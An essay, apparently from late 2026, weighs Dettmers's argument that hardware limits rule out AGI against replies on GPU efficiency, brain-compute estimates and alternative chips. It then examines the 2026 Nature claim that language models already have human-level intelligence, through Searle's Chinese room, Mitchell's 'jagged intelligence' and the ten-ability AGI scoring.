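Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. In language models, this is fairly well established. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error L falls with the amount of computation C used to train it, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Reducing the error by 10 percent therefore takes (1/0.9)^20, or about eight, times as much computation, and reducing the remaining error by another 10 percent multiplies the computation by about eight again.

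According to Dettmers, this mattered less while GPUs were also improving exponentially, because the cost of progress then rose only about linearly. He says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as lower precision. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to be moved and roughly doubles the speed, and going to 4 bits does so again. But his own research suggests that the losses from going much lower roughly cancel the gains.

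Dettmers expects some further gains from racks, the cabinets in which dozens of chips work together, but thinks those gains will run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". He thinks scaling as a whole has "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

The claim that costs used to rise only linearly seems to be wrong. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If companies were already paying exponentially more while chips improved, slower chip improvement won't necessarily stop them by 2027. But spending can't grow at this rate for long, since the cost of a training run would rise from a billion dollars to a trillion in about eight years.

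OpenAI researcher Noam Brown raised the same worry in 2024. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* quotes him as saying "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down". He proposed letting models think for longer instead. He reported that 20 seconds of thinking helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

A case from 2025 supports the view that size alone had become poor value. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that AGI was achievable "on current hardware". In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that Altman called magic, and withdrew it within five months. OpenAI evidently did not think the improvement was worth the cost. The withdrawal doesn't show that larger models had stopped improving, since GPT-4.5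 later did best in Jones and Bergen's first three-party Turing test.

### What kind of AGI Dettmers rules out

Dettmers writes in one of the essay's headings that AGI "will never happen", but concludes only that AGI "as commonly conceived" will not. His reasons concern GPUs, transformers and budgets, none of which would limit a Turing machine with unlimited time. These reasons could support a limit in practice, if no affordable hardware of any kind will ever be much better than today's, or a limit of present methods, if only GPUs have stopped improving.

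Dettmers's claim is easier to defend because he defines AGI as able to do everything people do, including physical work. He criticises people in the San Francisco Bay Area for leaving physical work out. Robots improve with more data, but he says data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. He adds that factories already have better specialised machines, and that a household robot is hardly worth having when he can unload his dishwasher in two minutes.

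Much of Dettmers's argument about robots concerns whether they would be profitable, not whether they could do the work. A robot that could do every household task would count towards AGI even if nobody bought one. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that caring for elderly people and people with dementia would be a more valuable use of robots than housework. The robot argument is irrelevant to AGI that does only mental work, so there Dettmers has to rely on his claims about chips and scaling.

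Even if progress is about to stop, the essay does not show whether it will stop below or above human-level intelligence, because it gives no estimate of how much computing that level needs.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads a team at Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that control how a GPU carries out a calculation. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that present systems are far from the limits of their hardware. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 percent of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed, and chips running finished models often use less than 10 percent.

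The possible gain is large but finite. Raising hardware utilization from 20 to 100 percent would make training five times as fast, a little over two doublings, and no real system reaches 100 percent. For running models, going from 5 to 50 percent would be a tenfold gain. These are one-off gains, like the hardware features that Dettmers lists.

Dettmers can also explain the low percentages by the limits of memory. If data reaches a chip too slowly, the chip may run at 5 percent of its arithmetic speed and still be working as fast as its memory allows. This would explain how he can call the efficient running of large models "largely a solved engineering problem" when Fu sees so much unused capacity. How much of the gap programmers can close depends on whether they can rearrange the work to move less data.

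In 2022 Fu and several colleagues published FlashAttention, a way to compute attention in small blocks that fit into a GPU's fastest memory. The usual method wrote a large table of intermediate results to slower memory and read it back. FlashAttention gives the same answer and trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast on the same chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects more such gains. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, kernels and chips together can combine many twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take about seven doublings, and Dettmers disputes that so many remain.

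Fu's other main point was that released models reflect old hardware. Companies take months to build a cluster, train a model and test it, so the models of late 2025 did not yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do. This delay is a good reason not to infer a plateau from one season's models, as Dettmers was inclined to do with Google's Gemini.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the unused capacity. They agreed on a good deal, including that AI's importance depends mainly on how widely people use it. Fu said that agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming. But Fu was defending generally useful AI, a much lower standard than Dettmers's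 definition of AGI, so both could turn out to be right.

### How much computing does a human-level mind need?

The human brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence, so people have tried to estimate how much computing would match it. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on this for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells:

- The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells.
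- On average, each carries about 0.1 to 1 signals a second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal may take 1 to 100 FLOP.

Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and the high ones 10^17. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and unlikely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much of what happens in a nerve cell matters for thinking. A cell's branches, proteins and slow chemical signals may do a lot of relevant computing, or an artificial system could ignore most of their detail. In a 2015 essay, Dettmers counted much of this detail and estimated about 10^21 FLOP per second, a million times Carlsmith's middle figure. One reply in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* is that his analysis makes more sense for copying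 a brain than for AGI. This seems right, because a program can do a brain's work without imitating its chemistry.

A Blackwell Ultra chip uses up to 1,400 watts, 70 times as much as a brain. The table shows how many of these chips would match each estimate if they ran at full speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP per second) | Blackwell Ultra chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
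| 10^13 | 0.004 | 6 watts |
| 10^15 | 0.4 | 560 watts |
| 10^17 | 40 | 56 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 400,000 | 560 megawatts |

The chip is more efficient than the brain by the lowest estimate, but the brain is 28 times as efficient as the chip by Carlsmith's middle figure. If the chips ran at 5 percent of full speed, every number in the last two columns would be 20 times as large. Matching the middle figure would still take only eight chips, while matching Dettmers's old estimate would take eight million.

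Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed, as Dettmers would expect. If each synapse needs one byte, the brain stores 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much would take about 350 to 3,500 chips. But nobody knows whether a machine with human-level intelligence would need to store as much as a brain does.

These figures are for running a mind, not training one. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, GPT-4 fell short of human-level intelligence because of its design, training or data, not because its developers lacked computing power. If Dettmers's old figure is right, the same 30 years take 10^30 FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

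### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts could therefore pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith used this limit for his upper estimate, on the assumption that the brain erases at least about one bit for each FLOP needed to match it.

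A Blackwell Ultra chip uses about 5.6 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If an operation on 16-bit numbers has to erase 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, that is about 200,000 times the minimum energy the laws of physics allow, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

But the Landauer limit doesn't settle whether computers can match human intelligence. It is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and it doesn't specify how many bits thinking has to erase. In theory, a reversible computer could use less energy because it never discards information. Knowing the limit also doesn't show engineers how to build a chip that comes close to it, and most of the energy in real chips goes into moving data and switching transistors reliably. Dettmers's argument is about these practical problems, so he could be right even though chips are still far from the Landauer limit.

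As a doctoral student, Dettmers wrote that the brain packs in far more computing than any classical computer people will ever design. He argued that a silicon chip as dense as the brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture one even if cooling were not a problem. His example was memory chips stacked in layers, so many of which came out faulty that they were barely worth making. Leading GPUs now come with memory stacked about a dozen layers high, so that obstacle was temporary. He may still be right that silicon will never be as dense as the brain, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

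### Alternatives to the GPU

Even if Dettmers is right about GPUs, his argument may not apply to other hardware. The reader who suggested care work for robots also objected that the essay leaves out memristors, components whose electrical resistance can store a weight. In a grid of memristors, the current through each one is its input voltage multiplied by its stored weight, and the currents add up where the wires meet. So the grid computes a weighted sum without fetching any weights, which avoids the problem Dettmers considers most fundamental. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nerve cells, also keep memory and computing close together.

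So far no one has used either kind of hardware to train a leading language model. Memristors are imprecise, their values drift, and converting signals between analogue and digital form takes energy. They are a reason to doubt that the limit is permanent, but they give little reason to expect rapid progress before 2028.

NVIDIA already sells a less radical alternative, racks of 256 Groq processors that keep their data in fast on-chip memory and work alongside its GPUs. This is consistent with the essay, since Dettmers expected the remaining gains to come from combining chips in better ways.

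### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is too strong, because it has kept improving, though considerably more slowly. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit calculation and stacked memory, so comparing it with the Blackwell Ultra at 16 bits leaves out most of the one-off gains. In eight years, speed rose 20-fold and speed per watt about fourfold. Even if the new chip costs five times as much, speed per dollar also rose fourfold. That is a doubling about every four years, compared with every two and a half years in Epoch AI's study of GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Memory speed rose only about ninefold, which is consistent with Dettmers's argument.

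He also wrote that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in 2026, and estimates of how much better it is vary widely. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that it was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how long systems take to train set models. In July the company claimed about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier Blackwell racks (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). In August *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gave NVIDIA's own measurement of up to 30 times the output per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra racks when agents write code.

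SemiAnalysis, which doesn't sell chips, found gains of very different sizes in one study. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that Rubin produced up to 67 times as much per dollar as Blackwell Ultra when systems had to deliver 170 tokens a second. But compared with the best Blackwell Ultra setup, Rubin would earn only 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt. The older racks probably perform so poorly at that speed that almost any improvement looks huge. A doubling in training speed is still meaningful, so Dettmers was probably wrong about this generation. However, SemiAnalysis credits the gains largely to designing the chips and their connections together, where he said some progress was still possible.

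Software has improved faster than chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* argues that most of a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of AI comes from software. Dettmers pointed out that the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai had come close to the best models with few resources. He took this as a warning to companies that had spent heavily on data centres, but it also shows that models can improve without better chips.

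Algorithmic progress may depend on scale, though. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 and found that most helped only modestly. The largest gain came from replacing older recurrent networks with transformers, and it grew with the amount of computation. If scaling stops, gains of this kind may slow too.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives the best overall picture of whether AI has reached a plateau. It combines many benchmarks by assuming that model m scores about

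σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

on benchmark b, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. There was no plateau in the first nine months after Dettmers's essay.

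The index is consistent with his rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, since it has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year while spending has grown rapidly. But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. When Epoch introduced the index, it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress is linear in points and exponential in the length of tasks. The index also can't show how much of the rise came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

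Dettmers forecasts that rack-level improvements will run out in 2026 or 2027 and that scaling has one or two years left. Neither forecast can be judged before the end of 2027. If companies train much larger models in 2028 and these are clearly better, he will have been wrong about scaling. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of electricity, money or willingness to continue could stop scaling even if chips still had plenty of room to improve. Hsiao's report describes electricity as the scarce resource, and Asianet Newsable reports that investors have begun to question the pace of spending after AI executives called for more caution.

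## The 2026 claim that human-level intelligence has already been reached

Two months after Dettmers wrote that AGI will not happen, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current large language models are already generally intelligent. (Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) If the article is right, every claim that computers could not perform as well as people was wrong, whether strong or weak.

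The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that language models were already general. They compared these models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was a general-purpose computer even though it was far slower and less reliable than later ones.

### What Chen and colleagues require

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, in areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold, because any would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it beats them at arithmetic.

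They make much of their case by removing requirements for human-level intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, San Diego, they do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They also do not require a system to work like a human brain or surpass human ability.

They sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people do. They argue that the best models have reached the expert level, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

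They also answer common objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes along with replies from philosophers:

- Models state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biases.
- Models have no body. They answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.
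- Models do not form goals of their own. They answer that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that speaks only when asked and is always right, would still be intelligent.
- Models need far more examples than children do. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.
- Models have no model of the world. They answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

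The answer about the chess master is the weakest. It works for skills a system already has but leaves out the ability to learn new ones quickly, which is the focus of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story raised a different problem with the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but call it anthropocentric to include controlling a body. They could reply that movement is not a cognitive task, but much of their argument would then depend on which tasks count as cognitive.

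### Does good performance show intelligence?

The philosopher Edward Feser replied within days on his own website. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". The circularity is easy to repair, because Chen and colleagues list the kinds of task they mean.

Feser's more serious objection is that their definition cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold rather than pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Ability in mathematics or science follows from that capacity but is not the same thing.

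Feser also argues that we already know AI only imitates intelligence, because we know how it works. However good a stage magician's trick is, we know it isn't magic because it relies on sleight of hand and other ordinary methods. Likewise, he argues, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning. But nerve cells also respond only to physical and chemical signals, and people still understand things. Feser holds that the human intellect is not purely material, which would answer this objection, but his argument then depends on that much larger claim.

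Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored responses, like the one Chollet imagined, could answer anything a person typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Good performance therefore does not guarantee intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of it, because no such table could exist. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are 27^500, or about 10^716, possible 500-character inputs. Maudlin also argued that we should consider everything we know about how a system came about, just as we would inspect fruit more carefully if we knew somebody was selling convincing fakes. This is a good reason to test machines harder than people, but not to ignore the results.

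Vannacci (2026) argues in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that we don't need intelligence to explain what language models do, because we know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. But this describes how engineers train a model and hardly explains how the trained model solves a particular problem. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but asks for behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could meet that condition, because its mechanism produces everything it does.

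### Searle's Chinese room

Feser's point about symbols and meaning comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that no one could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

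The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other system fails too. Similarly, a computer can run a program that imitates a different computer, and the two can have quite different abilities.

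According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection to the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "hamburger" could be linked to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. He could follow rules for those too, without knowing that some came from a camera or that others moved the robot's legs.

The thought experiment seems convincing partly because the rule book sounds manageable. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the 2025 Turing test, does roughly 810 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, Searle would need about 26,000 years to produce one token. This makes it harder to trust our intuitions about what such a system could understand, though it doesn't refute his argument.

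Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. His critics can reply that a simulation of somebody adding two numbers does produce the sum. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like the rainstorm or the addition. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour and other mental states, so they think understanding is more like addition. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* article's conclusion to this theory, and Chen and colleagues do call intelligence a functional property.

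Searle's argument concerns understanding, so no level of performance could refute it. He assumed from the start that the Chinese room's answers were perfect. He claimed a limit in principle, which would apply to future computers too, since new hardware or training would only change the rule book. This doesn't limit what computers can do, and someone could accept the whole argument and still expect them to take over every intellectual job. The limit also doesn't apply to all machines, since Searle regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could understand.

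A reader of Feser's website asked whether there is any specific task that computers will never do because it requires real intelligence. Feser does not name one in his post. He writes that a lack of understanding causes programs to make mistakes, but that more data may fix each mistake and produce only "a more convincing simulation".

### Mitchell on uneven abilities

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a testable argument against the claim. She argues that models do extremely well on some problems but fail on others that look much the same to a person. For example, researchers at Apple found that several models did far worse on school arithmetic problems when irrelevant remarks were added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than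 average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter.

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on *g*. An olympiad medal is strong evidence that a student is good at other mathematics, but weaker evidence that a model is. Exams for people are also designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet.

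Mitchell's examples weaken the evidence for the expert level, but they are faults of particular models that later ones may not share. Uneven abilities don't prove that a system is below the human level either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, so that it can't be placed on a single scale from low to high. People also look uneven when compared with computers, for instance at multiplying long numbers. The failures that count against a machine are those at things nearly everyone can do.

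Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add evidence about reliability in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. When people and language models judged the trustworthiness of news sources, they often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident. This is a better objection than pointing to errors, because a mistake is easier to allow for when the person who made it was unsure.

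Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. But companies can be slow to adopt even very capable systems, so a small economic effect doesn't show that the systems lack intelligence.

### Scoring ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far models are from the human level. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on how people's test scores vary together. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

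| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking result is the score of zero for storing long-term memories. The tests measure, for example, whether a system can remember the gist of a story later, or keep following a correction without a reminder. A trained model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't keep what it learns in one conversation unless another program saves notes for it.

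The total depends on choices that the theory does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the weights, the method of combining the scores and the conditions for memory among them. GPT-5 gets 57 percent with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses how to combine the scores. Letting a model keep a notebook could affect the total just as much, judging by how far memory raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

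Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard list in this tradition has 16 broad abilities, and that they excluded six physical or sensory ones, including touch, smell and coordinated movement. If all 16 had equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total would fall from 57 percent to about 36 percent.

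A score below 100 percent also doesn't show that general intelligence is absent. A deaf person would lose points for hearing, and someone with severe amnesia would lose them for memory, yet we wouldn't say that either lacks general intelligence. One commenter on Daily Nous likened language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. But people with that condition usually can't hold an ordinary job, so the missing ability matters a great deal for claims that machines can do human work.

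Hendrycks and colleagues had put no newer scores on their website by August 2026, so the evidence about later models is indirect. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by analysts at the consultancy Forrester, notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games but lost what it had learned when the run ended. It adds that current models do not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

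### Is there a human level?

Some critics think the question itself is confused. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Angshul Majumdar had made a stronger claim in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026). He argued that "human-level" doesn't name a well-defined property, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed a set of tasks on which to compare them with machines. People are not general in any strict sense, since they are adapted to the tasks they usually meet.

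Majumdar also argued that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose a system succeeds at 99 percent of familiar tasks and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the pass mark is 95 percent. If 95 percent of the tasks are familiar, it scores 95.05 percent and passes. If 94 percent are familiar, it scores 94.26 percent and fails. But the system does hardly any worse on the second mix, and the difference looks important only because the pass mark is sharp. It would be more worrying if every task changed slightly, as in the kiwi example, and the system failed at most of the new versions.

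He is right that nobody can define an exact human level, but a term without an exact boundary can still have clear cases. A system that did every mental task as well as the best human specialist would have reached the human level on any reasonable mix of tasks. The argument does mean that for a system near the boundary, there may be no fact about whether it has matched people until somebody specifies which tasks and which people to compare.

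Researchers at Google DeepMind divided AGI into levels. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, they compare a system with people who are skilled at each task, because employers do not hire people at random. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI performs as well as the 90th percentile. In their 2025 update, they still placed existing models at "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent". Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict partly because they compare models with people in general.

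### Who keeps moving the standard?

People who think AI has reached the human level often complain that critics raise the standard after each success. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI systems humanlike. He also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that once a machine can do something, people downgrade that ability to a mechanical skill so that they can still think of themselves as special.

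There is some truth in this, but people often had a good reason to change their minds. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have got to the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing else. Programs solved Winograd schemas by using shortcuts, and in a Turing test interrogators judged ELIZA to be human about as often as GPT-4o. In each case, the test was easier to pass without general ability than its makers had expected. It is no more dishonest to drop a test for that reason than to drop a medical test because it gives false positives.

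A new requirement is fair if ordinary people meet it and the old test didn't check for it. Long-term memory qualifies, and Hendrycks and colleagues required it almost a year before Astra came out. It would be unfair to require revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly anyone makes them. Forrester accuses Marcus of demanding too much in this way. Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition, but in a bet about AGI he lists ten other requirements, several of which sound to Forrester like superintelligence.

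Others have lowered the standard. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. Companies also have money at stake in the definition. Under an agreement from October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and an expert panel must confirm any announcement that it has done so.

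Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard as well. They appeal to older definitions, such as one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter measured an agent's intelligence as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(μ) is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. This definition does reward flexibility, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and no point on its scale is marked "human". It can't settle whether Chen and colleagues set their standard too low.

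### GPT-6 Astra under different definitions

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" three days after GPT-6 Astra's release, and Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, as the table shows.

| What matching people requires | Has Astra done it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and strong performance on mental tasks, with gaps allowed | Yes | Chen and colleagues thought that weaker models had already done it |
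| The level of the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Unclear | It is far above that level in mathematics, but nobody seems to have published a rating across the whole range |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not | What it learns does not last beyond the session |
| Physical as well as mental tasks | No | It is a language model without a body |
| Understanding, in Searle's sense | No | It runs a program, and no score could change that |

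If human-level intelligence means doing the range of human mental tasks about as well as people do, Astra seems close on tasks that a person could finish in one sitting with all the materials at hand. It is much further from human level on work that depends on what someone has learned over months in the same job. Saved notes can make up for some of this missing experience, but nobody has shown that they can fully replace it.
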